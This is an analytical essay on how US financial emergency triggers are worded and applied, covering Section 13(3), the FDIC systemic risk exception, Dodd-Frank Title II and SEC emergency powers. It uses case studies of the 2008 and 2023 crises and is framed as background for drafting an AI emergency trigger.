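# Open-worded and numerical triggers for declaring financial emergencies, and what they teach about an AI emergency finding

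## What an emergency trigger is and why its words are often left open

An emergency power lets officials do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as lending public money to a failing firm or paying out more than an insurance scheme promised. A trigger is the legal condition for using that power. Legislators usually write it in open words, such as "unusual and exigent circumstances", but occasionally use a number instead. Officials have had to apply financial triggers in real crises, sometimes overnight, so those triggers are the obvious place to look when wording one for an emergency caused by artificial intelligence.

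One such crisis ran from Friday 10 March to Sunday 12 March 2023. On the Friday, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, after a run by its depositors. Most of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 limit that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees. Under a rule called the systemic risk exception, the FDIC could cover the excess at a cost to its insurance fund only if the Treasury Secretary decided that following the ordinary rules "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability".

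In *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, a staff memorandum to the FDIC's board, Tetrick (2023) addressed whether the phrase applied. Two lawyers signed the memorandum at 4:49 and 4:51 on the Sunday afternoon. The transcript in the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023) begins at 5:03. The chairman announced that one word would change from "may" to "will", staff presented the case, no member asked a question, and the board voted and adjourned by 5:17. Members had received the papers beforehand, so they had more than those fourteen minutes to deliberate, but the whole process still took only roughly two days, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. That same Sunday, Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) jointly announced that all depositors would get their money at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's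 regulator had closed that day.

The Secretary's decision was a finding, which is an official's formal decision that the facts meet the trigger, usually in writing and with reasons. The trigger was a standard, meaning open words that leave the official to judge each case. Lawyers contrast standards with rules, whose content the legislature settles beforehand. A threshold is a numerical rule, met when a measured quantity crosses a number fixed in advance. Ordinary bank supervision has many thresholds. After 2010, for instance, a bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets came under stricter federal requirements without anyone having to judge whether it was dangerous. A mixed trigger combines open words with a number. For example, a fall in deposits of a stated size might create a legal presumption of emergency, which the Secretary could rebut with reasons.

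### Open texture

Part of the reason for writing standards is that we "cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which we will use our terms, as the philosopher Friedrich Waismann put it in a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*. Waismann named this problem "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) reproduces his opening example, in which someone says there is a cat next door and a second person goes and finds it there. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, the way people have used the word "cat" would not settle whether it was still one, because nobody ever needed it to. Waismann thought the same of gold, which looks about as precise as a concept can get, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and then turn out to emit a new sort of radiation.

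Shapiro and Roberts say more exactly that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, but people can remove vagueness by agreeing on a rule, such as calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. A drafter can therefore use a number to make "serious" precise, but not to close every gap in "financial stability", because whoever picks the number must first pick what to count, and the next crisis may involve something else.

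Many philosophers would exempt gold from this argument, because scientists eventually discover what gold is (the element with a certain atomic number) and so settle the strange cases. Even if they are right, scientists could not have settled the meaning of "serious adverse effects" by five o'clock on a Sunday. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann blurred what a word means with what we can know, and was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. That may well be right as philosophy, but drafters still face cases they did not foresee.

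The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are plainly vehicles, but bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars are doubtful. Whoever has to decide about the toy car can only ask whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in relevant respects. The answer may be reasonable, but Hart held that it is in effect a choice.

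He gave two reasons why legislators cannot spare officials that choice. The first is ignorance of fact, since legislators do not know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring. The second, which he called indeterminacy of aim, is that they have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee. Legislators who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, because nobody thought of the child. A rigid definition of "vehicle" would settle that question "in advance, but also in the dark".

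*"Open texture" of legal language* (2016) points out that the term "open texture" changed meaning when Hart borrowed it from Waismann. Waismann had distinguished open texture from vagueness, whereas Hart wrote of a rule's "fringe of vagueness" and conflated the two. The narrower sense is the one that matters for emergency law. In that sense, people agree on a word's clear cases but stop agreeing when an unforeseen case arises.

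Congress wrote the systemic risk exception in 1991 as a tool for dealing with individual failing banks. Its wording left open whether it could also support aid to banks generally, and that question arose in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), officials used the exception to justify two programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones. Congress settled the question only in 2010, when it limited the exception to banks for which the FDIC had already been appointed receiver.

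Ambiguity is a different and easier problem. An ambiguous word has two or more settled meanings, and the context normally makes clear which one is meant. For example, "may" expresses a possibility in the FDIC board resolution's statement that New York's regulator "may close" Signature Bank, but it gives permission in a sentence such as "the FDIC may protect depositors." When the context leaves doubt, the drafter can choose a clearer word.

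Legislatures also sometimes leave words open on purpose. Hart described legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or run a "safe system" of work, and then leave an agency to work out what that means. The extremes are still clear (an extortionate rate is not fair), but between them no single answer is correct, and the agency has to find a reasonable compromise among interests. "Serious adverse effects" looks like a delegation of this kind. The Congressional Research Service says such powers are broad because the dangers they address are unpredictable and move fast.

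Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, thinks Congress has given away far too much power, leaving unelected regulators to make choices that belong to Congress. By her count, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the 2008 crisis, uses "systemic risk" 39 times and "financial stability" 108 times but defines neither. Her complaint about who chooses and how freely is fair. But if Hart is right, a definition would only have narrowed the choice, and somebody would still have had to make it.

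Hart did think that fixed rules work well in some areas. A rule against killing works because the wrong of killing nearly always outweighs other considerations, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. It is harder to write a fixed rule for "reasonable care", since what counts as careful depends on the circumstances. Bank failures seem closer to reasonable care, because the failure of a mid-sized bank can pass almost unnoticed in one year and start a panic in another.

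### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger, however loosely worded, settles a handful of separate matters. The systemic risk exception happens to show all of them.

| Part | What the drafter must settle | In the systemic risk exception |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What is in danger | "economic conditions or financial stability" |
| Degree | How bad the harm must be | "serious adverse effects" |
| Likelihood and tense | Whether the harm has happened, would happen or could happen | "would have" |
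| Causal link | Whether the power would help | Action under the exception "would avoid or mitigate" the effects |
| Decider | Who makes the finding | The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President |
| Vote | Whose agreement the decider needs | Written recommendations from the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, each by two-thirds |

The Secretary must find that obeying the ordinary cost limits would do serious damage, not that the bank's failure would. This means comparing what would happen if uninsured depositors were protected with what would happen if they were not.

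The verb form in a trigger affects what officials must show. They can check "has" against the record, but "would" requires a forecast, and "could" requires little more than a plausible story. On 12 March, the FDIC's board found that severe financial conditions "exist" and that compliance with the ordinary rules "would have" serious adverse effects. Its findings also covered a third bank, First Republic, which regulators had not closed and did not close that weekend. A trigger worded "has caused serious adverse effects" would have required the board to wait until the damage had occurred.

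Officials can also change how severe and how likely a threat must be without any change in the statute. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, decides whether a financial firm that is not a bank could threaten financial stability and so needs federal supervision. In the Council's 2019 guidance, Skinner reports, the firm had to threaten "severe damage" to the broader economy. In its 2023 documents, the Council lowered this to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity, although the words "financial stability" in the Act had not changed. It also dropped the duty to consider how likely the firm was to get into trouble.

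The last two rows of the table partly make up for the loose wording of the others. When Congress was writing the exception in 1991, the Treasury said its purpose was to allow action when there was a broad consensus within government that systemic risk exists. The two-thirds votes are the only number in the trigger, so Congress specified how many people had to agree that the danger existed but left the assessment to their judgment.

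### What the words refer to, and how a trigger goes wrong

Financial stability means, roughly, that the financial system keeps taking deposits, making loans and moving payments, even under strain. Systemic risk is the danger that it stops doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) defines systemic risk as financial market risk that threatens financial stability, which is accurate but of little help to a drafter. The GAO's fuller definition, which Skinner cites, is the risk that an event will disrupt the financial system's activities enough to significantly harm the real economy.

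Neither term has an agreed measure, partly because the harm can spread in several ways. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, distinguished four: one firm's failure inflicts losses on its counterparties; forced sales push down prices and cause further losses; frightened depositors or investors run from a whole class of institutions; or a piece of market machinery breaks. Distress at large financial firms was central to the crisis of 2007 to 2009 but not to the turmoil of spring 2020, so a measure built from the earlier crisis would have tracked the wrong part of the system in 2020.

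Accurate measures of financial stress can differ widely, as they did in March 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes a weekly index of financial conditions that combines 105 measures, scaled so that zero is the average since 1971. The GAO found that conditions on this index tightened before and after the bank failures but stayed looser than average throughout. An official using zero as the threshold would have found no emergency. Yet the FDIC's staff could point to an index of regional bank shares that had just had its worst week since 2009.

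A trigger can fail in two ways. One is a missed emergency, in which a real emergency does not fit the trigger's words or officials do not use the power in time. The other is a false declaration, a finding of emergency where there was none. Wording that reduces one risk usually increases the other. For example, replacing "would" with "could", or "severe" with "substantial", makes a missed emergency less likely and a false declaration more likely.

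Failing to declare an emergency and declaring one unnecessarily are both expensive. A financial crisis can cost the economy far more than the FDIC would spend on rescuing depositors. But rescues are expensive too. The FDIC puts the cost of protecting uninsured deposits in 2023 at $16.7 billion, which it set out to recover from 110 other banks. Large depositors also now have less reason to care whether their bank is sound. The Congressional Research Service warns of "itchy trigger fingers", noting that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own.

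It is unclear whether March 2023 was a false declaration. The GAO judged that the intervention probably helped, but it could not say what would have happened otherwise, and the Federal Reserve had announced an emergency lending programme at the same time. Other emergency findings are hard to judge for a similar reason. A missed emergency leaves failed banks as evidence, but the calm after a finding looks much the same whether the power worked or was not needed. The historical record therefore probably understates how often officials have declared an emergency that did not exist.

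## Reading the main financial triggers clause by clause

In the systemic risk exception, Congress spelled out the harm, how bad it must be and how the power must help. Other financial triggers leave some of this out. The least detailed is Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, make emergency loans "in unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress didn't name a harm or say how bad it must be. An official can infer little more from the phrase than that something abnormal and urgent must already be happening.

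The limits that have stopped Fed loans are mostly in the clauses around the phrase. The phrase alone would allow the Fed to lend to almost anyone in any bad week.

### Section 13(3) in the 1930s

*The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) traces the wording to a law of February 1932. The law let the twelve regional Reserve Banks lend to their member banks "in exceptional and exigent circumstances" on security they would normally refuse. The borrower could have no more than $5 million in capital and had to have run out of the assets the Fed usually accepted. Five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to approve each loan, and the interest rate had to be at least one percentage point above the highest ordinary rate. The power was due to end on 3 March 1933, but Congress later extended it by a year and, during the banking panic of March 1933, dropped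 the five-vote rule.

Congress took a week to pass Section 13(3). On Saturday 9 July 1932, Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, telephoned Senator Carter Glass to complain about a bill that would have let another government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, make loans to individuals. Hamlin said he would rather the Fed had that power. Glass introduced an amendment on Monday, and both houses had passed it by the following Saturday. By then the word "exceptional" had been changed to "unusual". Hamlin's draft, which might have explained the change, has not survived.

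The final text authorised the Reserve Banks to "discount" certain short-term business debts for "any individual, partnership, or corporation" that could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Five Board members again had to agree. The Senate had put a two-year limit on the power, but Glass removed it in the final negotiations between the two houses. If the limit had stayed, the Fed would have needed a new law to lend this way in 2008.

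President Hoover signed the act on 21 July and almost immediately told the Board that an emergency of the kind the act described "has now arisen". His evidence was a survey of businesses whose banks had refused them loans. The Board authorised lending on 26 July. The argument Sastry found in the Board's minutes was about the verb "discount". To discount a debt is to buy it for less than its face value before it falls due, whereas an advance is a loan against collateral. If Section 13(3) covered only discounts, the Reserve Banks could accept a narrow class of paper, mainly trade debts, but if it also covered advances, they could accept almost anything. Adolph Miller, a Board member, thought the wider reading was possible but advised trying the narrower one first, and the Board did.

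The noun "corporation" mattered even more. The Board decided that it did not cover banks, so banks outside the Federal Reserve System could not borrow under Section 13(3). By early March 1933 every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, and the circumstances were clearly unusual and exigent. President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to reconsider. The Board refused, even though four days earlier it had read the same three nouns in a new paragraph, Section 13(13), as including banks. Congress had to pass a separate law before banks outside the System could borrow.

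The Board renewed its authorisation every six months until July 1936. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* reports that the Reserve Banks made 123 loans in those four years, totalling $1.5 million, or about $12,000 each. The largest was for $300,000. Wheelock attributes the low total to the interest rate, which was higher than the rate for member banks, and to new laws in 1933 and 1934 that let the Fed lend to businesses on better terms. Under the 1934 law, which had no emergency condition, the Reserve Banks had approved 1,993 loans worth about $124.5 million by the end of 1935, according to Fettig (2008) in *The History of a Powerful Paragraph*. The emergency condition does not explain this difference, because the Board treated it as met for all four years of Section 13(3) lending, and the loans under the 1934 law could also run for up to five years.

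### Section 13(3) today

Congress has amended Section 13(3) three times without changing the adjectives "unusual and exigent". The notes in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, record what it did change. In 1935 it replaced "indorsed and otherwise secured" with "indorsed or otherwise secured", so that borrowers no longer had to offer both an endorsement and collateral. In 1991 it removed the restriction on the kinds of debt the Reserve Banks could accept. Long's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* says that Congress made this change with the 1987 stock market crash and brokerage firms' need for cash in mind.

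The largest change came in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the Fed had used Section 13(3) to rescue the creditors of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Congress deleted "any individual, partnership, or corporation" and allowed lending only through a "program or facility with broad-based eligibility". An emergency loan now has to satisfy all of these conditions, besides the adjectives and the five votes:

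- The borrower cannot get adequate credit from other banking institutions.
- The programme exists to supply liquidity, meaning ready money, to the financial system and not to save a failing company.
- The borrower is solvent, and its collateral is good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Treasury Secretary has approved the programme in advance.

The Board must also send Congress its justification within seven days and an update every thirty.

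Congress required the Board to set out the details in a regulation. That rule, Regulation A, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Availability and terms of credit* (2022). It repeats "unusual and exigent circumstances" without defining the phrase, but sets numbers for many of the other conditions. At least five borrowers must be eligible for a programme. A company counts as insolvent if it has generally not paid its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. New lending stops after a year unless five Board members vote that the circumstances "continue to exist" and the Secretary agrees. The Board must also review each programme at least every six months.

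*Extensions of Credit by Federal Reserve Banks* (Federal Reserve Board, 2015) explains the origin of the five-borrower minimum. The Board's draft had copied the statute's ban on programmes to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy. Several commenters pointed out that the Fed could get round this by putting two failing companies into one programme, and some asked for a minimum number of participants. The Board took the number five from a bill then before Congress. It also changed "a single and specific company" to "one or more specific companies", because otherwise the Fed could have rescued five failing companies together. The minimum prevents the most obvious evasion, a programme for two failing companies, and the open-worded test of purpose is meant to catch the others. The Board said that loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG would now be illegal, however unusual and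 exigent the circumstances.

Regulation A also uses interest rates to end lending. The Board must set a rate that is above the market rate in normal times but still lets borrowers get money in a crisis. As markets recover, private loans become cheaper than the Fed's, so borrowers leave without anyone having to find that the emergency is over. This is useful because the word "unusual" becomes harder to apply the longer an emergency lasts. By the fourth year of the Depression programme, scarce credit was hardly unusual any more, yet the Board kept renewing the programme.

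Some of the side conditions are easier to meet than they appear. The 1932 text required the Reserve Bank to obtain evidence that the particular borrower could not get credit. The statute still requires this, but Regulation A allows the evidence to be general market conditions or a certificate signed by the borrower's own chief executive.

Vacancies on the Board make the five-vote rule harder to meet, whatever the state of the economy. When all seven seats are full, five votes is a little over two-thirds. If two seats are empty, all five remaining members must agree, so any one of them can block a loan.

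Congress dealt with the worst cases in 12 U.S.C. 248(r), part of the U.S. Code's *Enumerated powers*. If fewer than five members are in office, all of them must agree. If five are in office but some are out of reach, as few as two can authorise a loan, provided that everyone available takes part and the vote is unanimous. They must then make extra findings in writing:

- Unusual and exigent circumstances exist, and the borrower cannot get adequate credit elsewhere.
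- Action is necessary "to prevent, correct, or mitigate serious harm to the economy" or to the stability of the financial system.
- They have tried every available means of reaching the absent members, telegraph included.
- The matter cannot wait until they do reach them.

The Fed must also be able to demand repayment of such a loan at any time. This fallback, which Congress added in 2002, applies when fewer people would be voting, and it requires more reasons than the main trigger does. It specifies a harm, a degree ("serious") and a causal link between the loan and the harm, none of which appear in the main trigger's famous phrase.

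### An attempt to settle the phrase

Eighty years after Congress wrote the words, William Poole urged a congressional committee to study "what this phrase means or ought to mean" (*Testimony of William Poole*, 2012). Poole had been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis for ten years and believed the Fed had abused its emergency powers in the financial crisis.

Poole compared the Fed to a police officer who has good reason to think a crime is going on inside a house. The officer may enter without a warrant because there is no time to get one. Poole argued that the Fed may likewise act alone over a weekend, but should go to Congress whenever Congress has time to act, even if the Fed expects it to refuse. By this test, Bear Stearns and AIG were emergencies. The Fed's programme to buy companies' short-term debt was not, because the Fed announced it on 7 October 2008 and made the first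 loans about three weeks later, which was longer than the two weeks or so Congress had needed to pass the government's main bank rescue fund.

Poole's test is attractive because an outsider can check it with a calendar. But it measures the speed of Congress rather than the danger to the economy, so a slow crisis that Congress ignores would never qualify. It also fits badly with 1932, because Hoover announced his emergency days after Congress had legislated on the same shortage of credit.

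Poole attached a 2009 memorandum by an anonymous lawyer. The lawyer found no discussion of the phrase in the congressional debates and no court decision interpreting it, and so looked at how people used similar words at the time. A law dictionary of 1933 defined an exigency partly as "something arising suddenly out of the current of events". But in 1937 a federal court held that the Depression was a "public exigency" that allowed the government to buy equipment without competitive bidding, so even the word that most suggests a time limit could cover a condition that had lasted for years.

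The memorandum concluded that the phrase covers unforeseen financial circumstances that call for immediate action, particularly to keep a business from failing. By the time Poole submitted the memorandum, Congress had prohibited that kind of rescue by changing who could borrow, without changing the phrase.

### The systemic risk exception

The trigger for the systemic risk exception is more complete but harder to read. Under 12 U.S.C. 1823(c)(4)(G), the Treasury Secretary can lift both the least-cost rule and a separate ban on increasing the insurance fund's losses to protect uninsured depositors. To do so, the Secretary must find that the serious damage would come from obeying these restrictions, not from the bank's failure itself.

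The bank has already failed by this point, and the Secretary's choice can't change that. Suppose its failure alone will cost the economy $50 billion, and making uninsured depositors take losses will add another $2 billion. On the statute's wording, the Secretary has to decide whether the $2 billion alone is serious, because the $50 billion will be lost anyway. If other banks' depositors would panic just as badly whether or not the uninsured depositors took losses, the extra harm is zero and the Secretary cannot make the finding.

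In practice nobody can separate the two amounts over a weekend, and the Secretary does not have to quantify either. Congress did not require the benefit of the help to exceed its cost. "Mitigate" has no minimum, so help that removed a small part of the harm would satisfy it. The "or" between "economic conditions" and "financial stability" widens the trigger further, since damage to either is enough.

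The voting requirements are much stricter than the adjectives that describe the emergency. The FDIC's board has five seats and the Federal Reserve's has seven, so when both are full, a two-thirds vote of each takes four directors and five governors. The Secretary must also agree, which brings the total to ten people in three institutions.

After the finding, the Secretary must document it and, within three days, notify two congressional committees and describe its basis. The FDIC must recover any loss to its fund through a special charge on the banking industry. The GAO must review the finding, including its likely effect on how banks and uninsured depositors behave. The Congressional Research Service reports that a recent law has widened the GAO's review and now also requires the failed bank's regulator to account to Congress for its supervision. A regulator whose mistakes contributed to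 the failure therefore has some reason to prefer that the exception not be used, though it may not have a vote on the decision.

Officials have used the exception six times, five of them in 2008 and 2009. None of those five involved a bank in FDIC receivership, the process in which the FDIC takes over a failed bank and winds it up. In 2010, Congress restricted the exception to banks in receivership, which would have ruled out all five earlier uses. To do this, it added a few words about the bank's legal status and left "serious adverse effects" unchanged.

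### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

Title II of the same 2010 law deals with failing financial companies that are not insured banks, such as a bank's parent company or a large brokerage. They would normally go through bankruptcy. Under Title II the government can have the FDIC wind them up instead. Congress broke the trigger into separate findings, which are in section 203(b) of the Act and in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*. The Treasury Secretary must find that:

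1. the company is in default or in danger of default;
2. its failure, and its resolution under the ordinary law, "would have serious adverse effects on financial stability in the United States";
3. no viable private alternative is available to prevent the default;
4. the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability;
5. using Title II would avoid or mitigate the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness;
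6. a regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that it can be ordered to convert into shares;
7. the company meets the Act's definition of a financial company.

The second finding differs from the systemic risk exception in two ways, though officials could easily treat them as the same test. First, the text in the U.S. Code joins the company's failure to its resolution under the ordinary law, so the harm from both counts. In the invented example above, the Secretary would be judging $52 billion in harm instead of $2 billion, which makes the finding easier to reach. Second, damage to "economic conditions" alone is not enough, which makes it harder.

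The other findings do more to narrow the power. Accounting evidence can help establish the first, because the Act defines default and danger of default by tests such as whether the company can pay its debts. The third requires the Secretary to show that no viable private-sector alternative exists, which is hard while a possible buyer is still in talks. The fifth requires the Secretary to consider the cost of acting, which Congress left out of the systemic risk exception. The sixth is a simple yes-or-no check.

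Separate findings make it easier to see where a decision is weak. For example, someone who accepts that a company is failing can still argue that a private buyer was available. The disadvantage is that one missing finding blocks the power, however bad the emergency. Under the U.S. Code, if the company objects, a court considers only the first and seventh findings.

Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must first recommend the action in writing. If the company is mainly a broker or an insurer, a different body joins the Fed in place of the FDIC. The recommendation must cover eight topics, including the effect of a default on low-income, minority or underserved communities. Long points out that the funds available at the outset may not exceed 10 per cent of the failing company's total assets. The receivership must end after three years, or five with extensions.

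### Defining the emergency itself

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act allows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to suspend or change its rules by immediate order in an emergency. In 1990, with the 1987 crash in mind, Congress defined an emergency as "a major market disturbance". The disturbance had to be either "sudden and excessive fluctuations of securities prices generally" that threaten fair and orderly markets, or a substantial disruption of the system for settling trades. A "substantial threat" of either was also enough.

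This definition is reasonably clear about what kind of harm counts. The word "generally" excludes the collapse of a single share, and a disaster that doesn't affect the securities markets is not an emergency for this purpose. The definition is much less clear about how severe the harm must be, because it replaces "emergency" with "major", "sudden", "excessive" and "substantial", none of which has a number attached. The likelihood required is low, because for price movements the SEC needs only a substantial threat of movements that would themselves threaten orderly markets.

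The definition also needed widening, because Congress had built it around the crisis that preceded it, as drafters tend to do. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had closed the New York exchanges, Congress added any "major disturbance" that substantially disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, securities markets or the processing of trades.

The SEC can make the finding by an ordinary majority, with no recommendation from another agency. Because the trigger is so easy to meet, the main restraint is the time limit on orders. An order lasts at most ten business days, or thirty calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency still exists.

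Congress wrote a more precise trigger in the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the FDIC guarantee the debts of solvent banks in a "liquidity event". The definition in the U.S. Code includes a broad reduction in market participants' ability to sell assets "without an unusual and significant discount", or to borrow against them without a similar increase in margin (the extra collateral a lender demands). Traders can observe discounts and margins every day, so officials know what to measure, though not how large a change is enough. The U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023) also requires a written evaluation of the evidence that the event exists, that inaction would have serious adverse effects and that the guarantees are needed. That would be a good model for a drafter who wants the finding to rest on data but does not trust any particular number.

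### How much the famous words matter

The adjectives "unusual and exigent" may still have some effect by discouraging requests that nobody records. The Fed made no Section 13(3) loans between 1936 and 2008, and Fettig mentions that it did not lend to the airlines after September 2001, when some observers suggested that it should. Perhaps the wording was part of the reason, but central bankers have plenty of other reasons not to lend to airlines. The wording was not the obstacle in 1966 and 1969, when the Board activated Section 13(3) and then made no loans, as Wheelock notes.

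The side conditions have limits too. The Congressional Research Service observes that the 2010 restrictions did not prevent the Fed from responding aggressively to the COVID-19 pandemic or from setting up a new lending programme in March 2023. The restrictions have mostly changed the form of the help, from loans to particular companies to programmes open to a whole market. That is still a clearer effect than anyone can show for the adjectives, since the loans allowed under them changed after 2010 even though the wording stayed the same.

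| Part | Section 13(3) | Systemic risk exception | Title II, section 203(b) | Section 12(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | None named, but lending must supply liquidity to the financial system | Damage to economic conditions or financial stability | Damage to financial stability in the United States | Disruption of securities prices, settlement or markets |
| Degree | "unusual and exigent" | "serious" | "serious" | "major", "excessive", "substantial" |
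| Likelihood | Circumstances must already exist | Obeying the cost limits "would have" the effects | Default or danger of default, and failure "would have" the effects | A disturbance, which can include a threatened disruption |
| Decider | Federal Reserve Board, with the Treasury Secretary's approval | Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President | Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President | SEC |
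| Vote | Five Board members, or a unanimous vote under the fallback | Two-thirds of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards | Usually two-thirds of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards | Ordinary majority |
| Expiry | New lending stops after one year unless renewed | None, but the bank must be in receivership | Three years, or five with extensions | Ten business days, or thirty calendar days if extended |

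## Deciding that the words are met: the findings of 2008, 2020 and 2023

When Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, ran short of cash in March 2008, the Federal Reserve had made no loan under Section 13(3) for more than seventy years. No court had interpreted "unusual and exigent", and officials had almost no practice in applying the words. The Board had used the power three days earlier to lend Treasury bonds to securities dealers, but now it had one night to judge whether a particular firm's collapse would be an emergency, which it had never had to do before.

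### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns borrowed much of its money through repos, which are very short loans secured on bonds. On Thursday 13 March, the firm told the New York Fed that many of its lenders would probably refuse to renew these loans the next day, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. The Board met at 9.15 on Friday morning. Its minutes, which the World Socialist Web Site (2008) quoted, give three grounds for lending: markets were fragile, Bear Stearns was prominent in them, and members expected "contagion" if it failed immediately. They agreed that a temporary loan was "the best alternative available".

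One of the five governors could not be reached that morning, so the other four relied on the fallback in 12 U.S.C. 248(r), which also required them to find that the loan would prevent or reduce serious harm.

The New York Fed lent the money through JPMorgan Chase and got it back with interest three days later. The run continued despite the loan. By Sunday, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, JPMorgan was the only viable buyer, but it did not want to finance all of Bear Stearns's assets. At a meeting that began at 3.45 that afternoon, the Board authorised a loan of up to $30 billion against the assets JPMorgan was worried about. The minutes, published later (Federal Reserve, 2008), describe the evidence in a few lines. Bear Stearns would have difficulty paying its debts the next day, and without a takeover or a guarantee there would be "serious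 disruptions to financial markets". The Board also opened a lending facility for all the primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Fed.

Few people would deny that this was an emergency. It was less clear that the loan met a side condition, which required it to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank. The loan was non-recourse, so if the assets securing it turned out to be worth too little, the Fed could not pursue JPMorgan for the difference. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, wrote to the New York Fed acknowledging that any loss might reduce the profits it hands over to the Treasury. The letter suggests that officials were not sure the loan would be repaid in full.

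### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 a.m. on Monday 15 September 2008. Officials issued no finding in this case, because the law did not require one when they decided against lending.

The words "unusual and exigent" did not prevent the Board from rescuing Lehman. According to the Federal Reserve (2008) minutes for that autumn, the Board noted on the Sunday that unusual and exigent circumstances "have continued" since March. It also relaxed the collateral rules of the dealers' facility in case a major firm had to be wound up. So when the Board let Lehman fail that day, it had already declared an emergency and was preparing for the failure.

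Officials have since said that they wanted to save the firm but legally could not, because it lacked the collateral. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the official inquiry into the crisis that a rescue would have meant "breaking the law". The Board's general counsel told the same inquiry that satisfactory security means being "pretty confident you will be repaid".

The economist Laurence Ball disputes nearly all of this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), which summarises a long monograph he published as a book in 2018. Some of his evidence is about what officials said at the time. From March until 13 September, Fed staff discussed lending to Lehman, but Ball found little in the record about its collateral and nothing about legal limits. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because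 investors had had time to prepare. He first cited inadequate collateral on 7 October, and later said he regretted not having been more straightforward in September. When the inquiry asked him in writing how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure.

Ball also compares the cash Lehman needed with the collateral it had. After marking down its doubtful investments, he puts its assets and its debts at about $570 billion each. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If all the other creditors had demanded their money at once and Lehman could sell nothing, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion and could have pledged $570 billion of assets. Ball thinks it really needed closer to $88 billion to last some weeks or months, and he counts at least $131 billion of assets that the dealers' facility already accepted as collateral.

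Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* replies that Lehman was probably insolvent, since potential buyers from around the world had looked at its books and decided not to buy. It cites an estimate that the firm's debts exceeded its assets by between $100 billion and $200 billion. Subtracting that shortfall from the collateral in Ball's worst case leaves between $370 billion and $470 billion. The higher figure would just cover the $455 billion, and the lower one would leave the Fed $85 billion short. Whether the collateral was sufficient therefore depended on valuations that nobody had agreed on.

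The reply is weaker as a defence of what officials said about the law. In 2008 Section 13(3) did not require a borrower to be solvent, and Money and Banking leaves the strict legal question to others. It argues mainly that lending to a firm widely thought bankrupt would have been unwise, because every other borrower from the Fed would have come under suspicion. That may be right, but it is a policy reason, and officials told the public they had no choice. Eric Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, gave both accounts in consecutive sentences the day after the bankruptcy. In remarks reported by Carrier Management (2014), he said that "we had no choice", since the Treasury would not put money in, and then "But we took a calculated bet".

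Ball's argument about the record is harder to answer than his argument about the balance sheet. He concludes that officials bowed to political pressure and underestimated the damage, and that Paulson, who had no authority over the loan, in effect made the decision. Outsiders cannot determine the officials' motives, but they can see that the side condition was loose enough to excuse refusing the loan as well as to permit making it. In an exchange quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, one participant calls the supposed legal barrier "pure spin", partly because the Fed's discretion was so broad and courts had no obvious way to review it.

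### AIG

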